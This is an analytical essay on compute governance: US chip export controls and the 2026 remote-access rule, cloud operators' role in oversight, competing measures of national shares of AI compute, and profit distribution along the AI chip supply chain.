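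Under the state laws, control normally means the power to direct another company, for instance through a majority of its votes. A cloud company with a minority stake and a long supply contract probably wouldn't count as an affiliate, even if the developer couldn't continue training without it. Its revenues then wouldn't count towards the revenue test, and the developer's safety plan wouldn't bind it. Leaving out those revenues doesn't change the test's result for the largest developers, whose own revenues exceed the threshold, but it could for a start-up with low revenues and a very rich partner.

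Rikap's evidence shows connections better than it shows control. A university that publishes with Microsoft may also publish with Google, and OpenAI and Anthropic each buy compute from more than one cloud company, which gives them some room to bargain. Contracts would be better evidence of control, because an exclusive supply clause, a right to see unpublished research or a veto over a sale would each show that a partner has power over the developer. A regulator could require companies to disclose such terms. The ownership list in the Illinois bill would reveal a cloud company's 10% stake in a private developer, but not a contract under which that company supplies nearly all of the developer's compute.

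## What does governing through the compute supply chain do, and where does it fail?

American state laws can do little to constrain a Chinese developer such as Moonshot. But Moonshot needs thousands of AI chips, and companies outside China make the best ones. Compute governance is the attempt to steer AI by controlling who gets such chips and what users run on them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for it.

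### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

AI developers need data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Data and algorithms are hard to control because anyone with a copy can make another for almost nothing. In the 1970s, for example, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because a few companies dominate several steps of its supply chain.

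Compute is detectable because training a frontier model takes a huge amount of equipment, usually in one place. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. A regulator could find a site of that size from planning applications, power contracts or satellite images. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Most large data centres hold mainly general-purpose servers, and an AI data centre can look much like them from above.

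Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep other people from using it. An operator can cut off a customer in minutes by closing their account, which is impossible with an algorithm that people have already read about. But because only the holder has this power, the American government can no longer exclude anyone from a chip once it has reached a warehouse in Shenzhen, so it has to act before the sale.

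Compute can also be measured. Officials can count chips and look up their speed, but they have no good measure of how talented a laboratory's researchers are. And because the supply chain has chokepoints, officials only have to deal with a handful of suppliers.

Sastry and colleagues connect these properties to three uses. The first is seeing who is building what, which relies on detectability and quantifiability because a government has to find the big clusters and measure them. The second is directing compute towards some developers and away from others, which relies on excludability. A government might give university researchers time on a public supercomputer, for example, or stop a rival country from buying chips. The third is enforcement, which relies on all of these properties because a regulator has to notice that a developer has broken a rule, measure by how much, and then cut off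 its computing. A concentrated supply chain makes all three easier.

The controls could also be narrow. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up only about one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022, so a government could regulate them without regulating phones and games consoles.

### Controls along the chain

Controls at the start of the chain are slow and broad. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government did not renew ASML's licence to ship an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine to China. Lacking such machines limits the chips Chinese factories can make for any customer, whether a hospital or an army, but the effect takes years to appear. A ban on selling finished chips works within months and can target particular buyers.

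Buyers can evade a sales ban by buying through a reseller in another country. Sastry and colleagues therefore discuss an international registry, in which manufacturers give each AI chip a unique identifier and every seller reports who bought it. An auditor who found a missing chip could then trace it to its last registered owner. Unregistered "ghost chips" would be a small problem, because almost nobody can build a factory that can make them.

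A location check would test whether a chip is where its owner says it is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. That rules out the Chinese mainland, but a customer there could still be using the chip over the internet.

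A government needs the help of data centre operators to deal with remote customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that operators act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. They would protect their customers' models from theft, record how much compute each customer used, check that customers are who they claim to be and, if a regulator required it, cut them off. The paper compares these roles with what governments already require of airlines, which must maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and sometimes refuse to let a person board. The rules would apply to the legal entity that runs the data centre, so a company such as Meta, which uses its own chips, could not avoid them by saying that it has no customers.

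Operators could also check whether developers report their large training runs honestly. The number of operations in a run is roughly

$$C = N \times p \times u \times t$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $p$ is each chip's peak speed, $u$ is the share of that speed the run achieves and $t$ is the time in seconds. Sastry and colleagues put an H100's peak at 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second and assume that a training run achieves 30% of it. On those figures, a developer who wanted to reach $10^{26}$ operations in 90 days would need about 43,000 H100s. The operator already knows $N$ and $t$, because it bills for them. It can therefore work out the largest model a customer could have trained without reading any of the customer's code.

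A developer might rent the 43,000 chips from one operator for 45 days and then move the half-trained model to another. Each operator would see only $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations. Heim and colleagues therefore want operators to record the rate of computing as well as the total, because a customer using 43,000 chips at once is noticeable even if the rental is short. If the developer used several operators at the same time, the operators would have to compare records to notice the training run.

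An operator can often tell training from inference, because a cluster that serves the public has constant internet traffic. But it cannot currently check which data a model was trained on, or whether the developer ran a safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Special hardware might one day let a customer prove such facts without revealing anything else.

An operator may also not want to check what developers are doing. Heim and colleagues point out that when an operator has invested in a developer, or is itself the developer, both gain from rapid progress and could agree to file false reports. They suggest outside inspections, whistleblower protection and perhaps licences for operators. These would help, but the problem affects many of the most important customers, since Microsoft has close financial ties with OpenAI, as Amazon and Google do with Anthropic.

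The United States briefly had part of such a scheme. An executive order of October 2023 made developers report training runs above $10^{26}$ operations and told the Commerce Department to make operators report foreign customers whose training runs were that large. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Heim and colleagues had warned that rules in one country could push customers towards operators elsewhere, and that foreign customers might not trust an operator that reports to Washington.

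Chipmakers could also build enforcement into the chip. Sastry and colleagues describe a chip that slows down or stops unless a regulator periodically renews its digital licence. Another design would let a chip communicate at full speed with only a fixed group of other chips, so that nobody could combine thousands of them for a large training run. Sastry and colleagues call such ideas highly speculative and warn that a hacker who gained control of the off switch could do great damage. Foreign buyers would also have a reason to choose a slower Chinese chip that the American government couldn't turn off.

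### American export controls since 2022

Governments have used export controls more than any other part of compute governance, so these controls are the best test of it. On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports for the US Commerce Department, barred sales to China of the chips most useful for AI and restricted the equipment for making advanced chips. It updated the chip controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). At the same time, it extended the equipment controls to 21 more countries under American arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. In December 2024, the Bureau added high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese chip designers had been buying abroad, to the controls.

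The most ambitious version was the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, in January 2025. It set up worldwide licensing for AI chips and controlled the weights of some closed models. Close allies could buy chips fairly freely, while most other countries faced limits. Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement but didn't describe it.

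The withdrawal may have opened a gap. Quartz (2026) reports concern that Chinese companies had bought Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In May 2026 the Bureau said in guidance that a company headquartered in China needed a licence wherever its subsidiary was, and that this requirement predated the diffusion rule.

Meanwhile, the administration had made some direct sales to China easier. From 15 January 2026, officials reviewed applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming they would deny them (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). Conditions in the Federal Register (2026) capped shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the amount that customers in the United States received.

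Chinese developers could still rent chips abroad that they couldn't buy, as in the invented case of the data centre in Malaysia. The rule of 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone exporting or transferring advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. Separately, the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

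"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each operation. An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 H100s. At 30% of peak speed, that many chips would take about 14 years to perform $10^{26}$ operations. The rule therefore covers customers far smaller than those that American state laws count as frontier developers.

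The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of data centres that share work as if they were one. A Chinese company could perhaps rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites. It could answer users' questions from all ten, but it would struggle to train one large model across them.

The American government has leverage over foreign operators because they need more chips. Data centres that already provide significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one may "face future export restrictions". That threat gives operators a strong reason to comply if they expect to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but much less reason if they are content with the chips they have.

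### What the controls have done to Chinese developers

The November rule is too new to have delayed a model by much, so the best evidence of its effect is what developers expect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with Moonshot who say the company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing.

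A longer interval between major releases would matter even if each new model were as good as before. Suppose every major Kimi release arrives three months behind the best closed models, the lag that Sebastian Raschka calculated for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Just before its successor came out, Moonshot's newest major model would be nine months behind if releases came every six months, and fifteen months behind if they came every twelve. Smaller updates between major releases would narrow the gap.

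This evidence is second-hand, and it concerns a complete cut-off that may not happen. Moonshot could gain from exaggerating the damage, since the public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027 and licences have yet to be issued. But a company that wants investors has a reason to play it down, so it is unclear which way any bias runs.

Z.AI, another Chinese developer, planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but hadn't done so by the 26th. The November rule had been in force for only a week, so it can hardly explain the delay. One of The Business Times' sources attributes it partly to American developers' safeguards against other companies distilling their models. The rule could still push the release into 2027. If Chinese models fall behind next year, it will be hard to tell how much of that is due to chips, because the rule and the safeguards came at the same time.

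There are early signs of an effect on operators. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are sounding out American clients to replace Chinese ones, and that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 has fallen by 7% since the end of October, to $7.19 an hour. Either a loss of Chinese customers or an ordinary increase in supply would explain the fall.

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science adviser, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American companies may not sell to Chinese firms, and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) adds that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable.

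Whether Kimi K3 is evidence against the chip controls depends largely on which chips Moonshot used to train it. Critics can point out that after four years of controls, the best Chinese model is only about three months behind. If Moonshot used smuggled or rented Blackwells, the small gap is evidence of poor enforcement, and better enforcement might widen it. If Moonshot used only chips it could buy legally, the controls matter less than their supporters think. Purchase records and data-centre logs could show which chips it used, but neither government has published any.

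Chinese chip production has grown under the controls but has not replaced imports. By 2023 a Chinese factory was making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei's phones, which many people had expected the controls to prevent. Sastry and colleagues report concern that the restrictions were speeding up China's efforts to build its own supply chain, though others replied that China had begun those efforts long before 2022. Wallerstein would expect something similar, since he thinks other states sponsor competitors until a quasi-monopoly erodes. But Huawei accounted for only about 6% of the world's AI chips in 2025, and if Moonshot's release schedule depends on foreign data centres, Chinese factories do not yet meet the company's needs.

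The gap between the best models also doesn't show how much AI each country can run. A developer with few chips can use most of them to build one excellent model and then have too few left to serve many customers. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, so the controls may have limited how much AI China can run more than how good its best model is.

### Efficiency, inference and older chips

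Even perfect enforcement would not stop better algorithms from reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability each year. If the requirement halved every year, matching a model trained with $10^{26}$ operations in 2026 would take $10^{25}$ a little over three years later, and many more developers could afford it. Z.AI says its newest model, GLM-5.4, has 750 billion parameters but matches models with two to three trillion. Scarce chips give developers an extra reason to look for such savings.

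Sastry and colleagues reply that better algorithms also benefit the developers with the most compute, so the most capable models will still come from a few companies that regulators can watch. This is a good answer for a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival, but a weaker one for a government worried about biological weapons, because a model that can help make a pathogen remains dangerous after a better model appears. For such cases, Sastry and colleagues suggest using the lead to build defences, such as systems that find security flaws before attackers do, but a lead of a few months leaves little time for that.

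Some dangerous models may never need much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than $10^{23}$ operations to train, about a hundredth as many as GPT-4. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat using one chip and $200. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute governance can't deal with models like these and that governments will need other tools.

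Training compute thresholds don't count inference, which Amazon has estimated makes up 90% of its AI computing. A few dozen chips may be enough to run a single copy of a large model, so small users are hard to find. But anyone who wants to serve millions of people, or run thousands of copies at once, needs a big data centre. Chip export controls therefore restrict inference as well as training, though much of the debate has been about training.

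Developers might also spread a training run over many small sites, which would make it harder to detect and weaken any rule that sets a limit for each data centre. This has been difficult because chips training one model must constantly exchange results, and links between cities are slower than cables inside a building. Better methods could reduce that traffic. The November rule covers split runs by adding linked sites together, but someone still has to discover the link.

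Developers can also get around controls on advanced chips by using older, weaker ones. If an older chip does a quarter of the work of a new one, a developer needs four times as many, along with more electricity and a bigger building. A rich company might well pay for that. Defenders of the controls can reply that raising the cost still helps, since a developer that pays four times as much for each training run will probably do fewer of them. This argument is stronger if the government wants to slow a rival than if it wants to stop one particular model, because a single determined buyer can often find the money.

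### A unit of analysis, or only a place to act?

The compute supply chain has no will or legal personality, so for every instrument applied along it, a state gives the order and companies carry it out. The American government issued the November rule, and exporters and operators have to find out who owns each customer. The rule's categories are also national, because whether a customer needs a licence depends on where its parent company has its headquarters. Sastry and colleagues themselves call compute a "point of intervention". On this view, the chain is only a convenient place to apply a rule, like the lease in the lead paint example.

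But a unit of analysis doesn't need a will. The neighbourhoods in the lead example had none, and Wallerstein's world-economy has no government. The supply chain is a useful unit if differences along it explain something that differences between states or companies do not, and in at least one respect they do. The American government has been able to keep many advanced chips out of China, but it has found no comparable way to stop Chinese developers from using published algorithms, even though the officials and the rival were the same in both cases. Chips are easier to control because they come from a few suppliers, whereas algorithms are easy to copy. A researcher would find this by comparing the inputs to AI and the steps that produce them, but could easily miss it by comparing countries.

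The supply chain is much less useful for explaining when policy changes. In January 2026 the American government made it easier for Chinese companies to buy H200s, and in November it made it harder for them to rent chips abroad. ASML, TSMC and Nvidia held much the same positions in the chain throughout. To explain the change, a researcher would have to study the American government, and could start with who wrote the November rule. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the official announcement, says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen the Bureau of Industry and Security issue a rule that it hadn't written.

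## Who controls the world's AI computing when it is counted by territory, operator and chip maker?

Researchers have counted AI computing in several ways, and the American share ranges from about a fifth to nearly all of it.

### Cloud regions in October 2023

Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted by territory, because a government can enforce its rules most easily at home. Of the 187 cloud regions in their October 2023 census, 101 offered at least one of the Nvidia chips they were looking for. China had 27 of these regions and the United States had 22. The other 52 were in 28 other countries.

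The ranking changes if we count only the best chips. Nvidia had launched the H100 that year, the A100 in 2020 and the V100 in 2017. Only nine regions offered H100s, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. Eighteen American regions offered A100s, against nine in China. Most Chinese regions relied on the V100, which American export controls didn't cover.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues then sorted countries by the best chip on offer. The United States, China and 15 other countries made up the "Compute North", which had A100s or H100s, chips suited to training. India was the only one of the 15 that they placed in the Global South. The 13 countries of the "Compute South" had only V100s, which are better suited to running finished models. The "Compute Desert" was everywhere else, including nine countries whose cloud regions had no AI chips. A government in the Compute North could require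 an audit of a developer's data before training began in a local data centre. A government in the Compute South could decide which finished models ran on local machines, and one in the Compute Desert could do neither.

These labels describe 2023, and some were odd even then. Taiwan was in the Compute South because its one AI region offered only V100s, although Taiwan made nearly all the world's AI chips. Finland was in the Desert, although the LUMI supercomputer in Kajaani had 11,912 AMD chips. The census left out supercomputers, private clusters such as Meta's, and the chips Google designs for itself.

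It also gave a region with a few hundred chips the same weight as one with tens of thousands. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, which presents the method as a tool for governments, names this as the method's main limitation. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, and none would or could say how many chips any region held, though they generally agreed that American regions probably had more. A count of sites would treat Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, and SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as equal, though the Huawei site has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

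Export controls explain why China had no H100s, but not why Brazil had none. The experts suggested that developers elsewhere could send training work to American data centres without losing much speed, so cloud companies had little reason to place their best chips in other countries. Being near the user matters more for applications such as voice assistants, which have to answer quickly. If the experts are right, a country can have many AI developers and still be classed as a compute desert.

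### The same regions, counted three ways

*人工智能计算主权* ("AI Compute Sovereignty", Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) repeated the exercise with nine cloud companies, which together had about 70% of the global market, and also recorded the nationality of the cloud company and of the chip vendor. The companies were Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States; Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China; and Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a total of 225 cloud regions, of which 132 offered AI chips, in 33 countries.

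Of the 132 AI regions, 27 were in the European Union, 26 in the United States and 22 in China, so the three were fairly even by location. They were far less even by the nationality of the cloud company. American companies ran 87 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. American companies therefore ran at least 61 regions outside the United States, and non-European companies ran at least 21 of the EU's 27.

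The count by chip maker is even more lopsided. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a summary of the Oxford data, puts American chip vendors' share at over 95% and reports that only the United States and China had any AI chips from domestic suppliers. The 95% is presumably a share of regions, since the method records which chips a region offers but not how many.

The American share is 20% when counted by territory, 66% by operator and over 95% by chip maker. The EU's share on the same three counts is 20%, at most 5% and zero. Counting by who fabricates the chips would put Taiwan first.

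Hawkins and colleagues think that which of their three levels is right depends on what a government wants, and that each involves trade-offs. Attracting data centres, for instance, can make a country's supply of computing more secure, but the centres use land, water and electricity. But they say a country is most sovereign when domestic cloud companies also own the data centres on its territory. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries meet that test.

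That last result depends heavily on the choice of companies. All nine came from the United States, China or Europe. No Japanese, Indian or Emirati company could appear as an operator, so Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates could not have passed the test. Hawkins and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that smaller local providers outside the census may matter in their home markets.

The two censuses also don't establish a trend. China's count fell from 27 to 22 even though the second census covered more companies, and Argentina, Chile and Peru dropped out. Cloud companies may have retired old chips, or the researchers may have changed which chips they counted, and either explanation is more likely than a wave of closures.

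### Data centres outside the United States

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) looks beyond the cloud regions that customers can rent to include supercomputers, private data centres and projects not yet built, but only outside the United States. The researchers put the same question about "sovereign compute projects" to an AI search tool for each of 193 countries and checked the results by hand. By the third quarter of 2024 they had identified 775 projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. Few projects disclosed how many chips they had, so the researchers used investment as a proxy for computing capacity.

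American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by value. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American shares were 27% and 56%. Chinese companies operated 8% of all projects, including some inside China, and 5% by value. Domestic companies in other countries operated 10% of projects and 11% by value.

Richardson and colleagues found no operator for 53% of the projects, which made up 36% of the value. The American share by value could therefore be anything from 48%, if none of the unidentified operators were American, to 84%, if all of them were. Among projects with an identified operator, the American share by value is 75% (48 out of 64).

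Richardson and colleagues suggest that the 48% may be too low for existing data centres, because planned ones often have no announced operator. The 75% is probably too high, because they began with a list of well-known cloud companies and so were more likely to recognise a Microsoft site than one run by a small local company. More recent data have a similar gap. *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026), an index from the American think tank CNAS, lists no disclosed foreign partner for 37% of its projects, which could mean that there is none or that nobody announced one.

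From the 48%, Richardson and colleagues estimate how much of the world's computing the American government could claim authority over. They take the 54% of capacity that stands in the United States, according to the market researcher Synergy, and add the American-operated share of the rest:

$$0.54 + 0.46 \times 0.48 \approx 0.76$$

Using the 56% for AI projects gives 80%. If every unidentified operator were American, the first figure would rise to 93%.

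The 76% is, as they say, a rough approximation. The 54% comes from a count of hyperscale data centres, the very large sites of the biggest cloud and internet companies, which also hold many ordinary servers. The 48% is a share of money, some of it for data centres that may never open. The dataset also has thin coverage of China, where there is little public information. If it missed $100 billion of Chinese projects with no American operator, the American share outside the United States would drop from 48% to about 38%, and the global estimate from 76% to 71%. American companies would still run a large part of other countries' computing, but the global estimate could be off by several percentage points.

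### Owners, users and customs records

Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from sales, company accounts and trade records. The five big American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google alone owned about 25% of the world total, the equivalent of around 5 million H100s.

Chinese companies' share of just over 5% excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI separately estimates that these amounted to 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, or roughly 3% of the world's stock. Including them would raise China's share to about 8%. The 90% confidence interval for the smuggled chips runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, which would put China's share between about 6% and 13%.

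The newest figures on location come from customs records, which are useful because chip companies do nearly all their advanced packaging in Taiwan and then ship the chips abroad. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share was still growing and reached 78% in the first half of 2026. The article also puts China's share at about 18% by number of chips, which is higher because so many of its chips are weaker models.

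Customs records can also be wrong. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of those exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling.

Location figures can also update the estimate from Richardson and colleagues. If 72% of AI compute is in the United States and 10% is in China, 18% is elsewhere. If American companies operate 56% of that 18% and none of the compute in China, about 82% of the total is within reach of American law. This is close to their 80%, but partly by coincidence, since their estimate started from a much lower American share.

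Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) counts chips by user. It estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's main AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceX's AI division 0.6 million. The ranges are wide enough that Google DeepMind could have been ahead of OpenAI. Together the five used about 6 million, or roughly 30% of the world total implied by Google's holdings. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three largest users, rent nearly all their chips, so they barely appear in a count by owner.

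Chinese developers are harder to place in these counts. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly by remotely using Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Those chips would be counted as Chinese only if computing were counted by user, and Epoch AI's figures on users cover five developers, all of them American.

| What is counted | United States | China | Source |
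|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions with AI chips, by location, 2023 | 22 of 101 (22%) | 27 of 101 (27%) | Lehdonvirta and colleagues |
| Cloud regions with H100s, by location, 2023 | 8 of 9 (89%) | 0 | Lehdonvirta and colleagues |
| Cloud regions with AI chips, by location, 2025 study | 26 of 132 (20%) | 22 of 132 (17%) | ITPro |
| The same 132 regions, by nationality of cloud company | 87 (66%) | 39 (30%) | The Decoder |
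| The same census, by nationality of chip vendor | Over 95% | No figure | Voronoi |
| Data-centre projects outside the US, by operator, to 2024 | 18% | 8% | Richardson and colleagues |
| The same projects, weighted by investment | 48% | 5% | Richardson and colleagues |
| AI compute since 2022, by location | 72% | About 10% | Epoch AI |
| AI compute at end of 2025, by owner | At least 71% (five companies) | Just over 5%, without smuggled chips | Epoch AI |
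| AI compute at end of 2025, by user | Roughly 30% (five developers) | No figure | Epoch AI |

The shares in different rows can't be added together or treated as competing estimates of the same quantity. An Nvidia chip in a Microsoft data centre in Dublin counts towards Ireland's share in one row and the United States' share in several others.

### Legal claims and actual control

Richardson and colleagues describe their 76% only as computing over which the American government might claim jurisdiction. They say that whether a claim leads to control depends on enforcement power, existing agreements between governments, and whether the company cooperates. A second government may also tell the company to do the opposite.

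An American company might run a data centre near Paris and rent part of it to a German developer. If Washington ordered the company to cut the developer off and a French court ordered it to honour the contract, the company would probably rather disobey the French court, because its managers and most of its money are in the United States. French police could enter the building, and the technicians live nearby, but this wouldn't help the developer much if an engineer in Seattle could close its account. If only staff in France could close it, the American order would have no effect until one of them agreed to carry it out. The outcome therefore depends largely on who holds the administrator passwords, which none of these datasets record.

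There is better evidence about access to data. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 allows warrants for data that American companies hold anywhere in the world, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that China's National Intelligence Law may also reach abroad. *Sovereign Compute*, from the newsletter ciphertalk, reports that Microsoft France confirmed under oath to the French Senate in June 2025 that it could not guarantee that data stored in France would be safe from American authorities. This is persuasive because Microsoft sells cloud services to European customers who worry about such access, so it had good reason to say otherwise. But copying a file requires much less control than deciding what a data centre does, because the company can send the copy without help from the host government and the customer's work continues as before.

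Shutting down a model is a more demanding test of control. The clearest case is still the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, which fits the table badly. Anthropic, the developer, owned very few of the chips that ran the models. It shut them down by no longer offering the service, so nobody had to touch a chip or close a data centre. An analyst with perfect data on location, operators and chip vendors could have missed the one company whose cooperation the US government needed.

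Chip designers' power is slower to take effect, because it covers future orders but not chips already sold. The figure of over 95% therefore exaggerates American control over the computing that other countries have today, and is a better guide to control over what they can add. Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa. American officials may have no operator to contact about these projects, but they could still block replacement chips, because every AI project in the dataset with information on its chips used American designs.

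The host government has the crudest power, since it can cut the electricity or seize the building. If it seized the building, it would have the chips but not the operator's engineers or account software, and perhaps no spare parts. Usually, far fewer parties can run a data centre on their own than can stop one. *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes many countries that now insist on full operational control, and in some cases majority local ownership, rather than just a data centre within their borders. Those terms could give local staff control of the passwords, but the country would still have to buy its next chips from somebody else.

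## Does AI production have a core and a periphery?

Counting chips shows who can use or withhold computing power, but not who makes the most money from it. AI production has something like a core and a periphery when judged by money. The companies that design and make AI chips are earning unusually high profits, while some of the people who label data for AI models have earned a dollar or two an hour. Wallerstein's theory explains those extremes fairly well, but it is less useful for explaining the steps in between and the countries where they take place.

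### Commodity chains and supply chains

In 1986 Wallerstein and Terence Hopkins defined a commodity chain as the network of work and production that ends in a finished good. According to Bair's 2014 overview of the field, *Editor's Introduction*, they had coined the term in 1977 for research on how new regions joined the world-economy in the sixteenth century. They would take a finished good, trace the steps that produced it, and ask where each step happened and who got the returns.

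The compute supply chain is a narrower concept than the commodity chain. It follows chips from the lithography machine to the AI developer and shows who could cut off whose supply. A commodity chain also includes labour and how the rewards are divided. Hopkins and Wallerstein even included the work of raising and feeding the workers.

Suppose a woman in Nairobi labels street photographs at home for a maker of self-driving cars, while her mother looks after the children. Neither woman appears in the compute supply chain, because neither supplies or uses chips. Both belong to the commodity chain, and the mother's unpaid work helps her daughter manage on low pay. The sociologist Wilma Dunaway complains, in an essay that Bair summarises, that most research on commodity chains ignores such unpaid work, much of which women do. A regulator who wants to stop a dangerous training run can ignore it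 too, but anyone who wants to know who gains from AI has to take it into account.

In the 1990s the sociologist Gary Gereffi and his colleagues shifted the focus of this idea to "lead firms", the companies with the most power over a chain, as Bair explains in *From Commodity Chains to Value Chains and Back Again?*. In a producer-driven chain, such as the one for cars, a large manufacturer controls its suppliers and often owns them. In a buyer-driven chain, such as the one for clothing, a brand may own no factories and still decide what its suppliers make.

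This was a gain because it showed how companies control production they don't own. World-systems analysts, who usually studied much larger regions and periods, gave firms less weight. The focus on firms also had practical uses. Campaigners against sweatshops traced well-known brands' clothes to particular factories and demanded that the brands enforce decent conditions there.

Wallerstein wanted to know how a whole chain divides its rewards, but researchers on what many now call "global value chains" more often ask how one company or country can move to a better-paid step, which they call upgrading. The World Bank and the World Trade Organization have adopted this approach. Bair objects that it rarely considers what one participant's upgrading does to everyone else.

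Matthew Mahutga, whose research Bair also summarises, did look at how different participants fared, by comparing hourly wages in the car and clothing industries across 96 countries. He used trade data to infer which countries had lead firms and which had dependent suppliers. In both industries, wages were higher in the countries with lead firms. But wages in the supplier countries fell only in clothing, and only after 1980, when brands could make factories in many low-cost countries compete with each other. So joining a chain as a supplier doesn't always make workers poorer, even if others gain more.

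Data labelling looks like clothing production in this respect, since a developer can move its orders between contractors in several low-wage countries. With advanced chips, the sellers have more bargaining power than the buyers. Nam (2026) reports in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* that long-term agreements already cover more than half of SK hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028, and that the Korean company expects memory to stay scarce through 2030. Gereffi's approach works best when a chain has an obvious lead firm, and AI doesn't have one.

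### Profits from chips to models

In Wallerstein's theory, the more monopolised a process is, the more profitable it should be. A fair test has to measure monopoly separately from profit, and the number of serious competitors is a rough measure. Recent results allow a comparison of four steps. Nvidia's figures come from the company itself, TSMC's from 박 (2026), *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*, and Anthropic's from Tully (2026), *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. The operating margin is the share of revenue left after the costs of running the business, before interest and tax.

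| Step | Company | Competition | Revenue | Operating margin | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | Over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity | $115.8 billion (quarter to October 2026) | 67% | Nvidia |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC | Makes nearly all AI chips | $46.7 billion (third quarter of 2026) | 58.7% | 박 |
| Memory | SK hynix | One of three main suppliers of high-bandwidth memory | About $79 billion (third quarter of 2026) | 80% | Nam |
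| Model development | Anthropic | One of several frontier developers | $16.3 billion (first half of 2026) | 10%, adjusted | Tully |

Chip design and manufacture fit the theory well. Each has one dominant company that keeps more than half of its revenue as operating profit. But staying ahead is expensive. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes a quarter-on-quarter fall in TSMC's gross margin to growing shipments of chips made with its advanced 2-nanometre process.

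Memory margins are harder to explain. SK hynix has the highest margin in the table, even though it has two large competitors and Nvidia has none of comparable size. Its revenue rose by 328% in a year and its operating profit by 632%, which implies that its margin was about 47% a year earlier. The same three companies dominated the market then, so the number of suppliers can't account for the rise, but a shortage can. Wallerstein's theory is about quasi-monopolies that last for decades, so one very profitable quarter is weak evidence for it. Having only three suppliers still matters in a shortage, because newcomers can't quickly build the factories that would end it.

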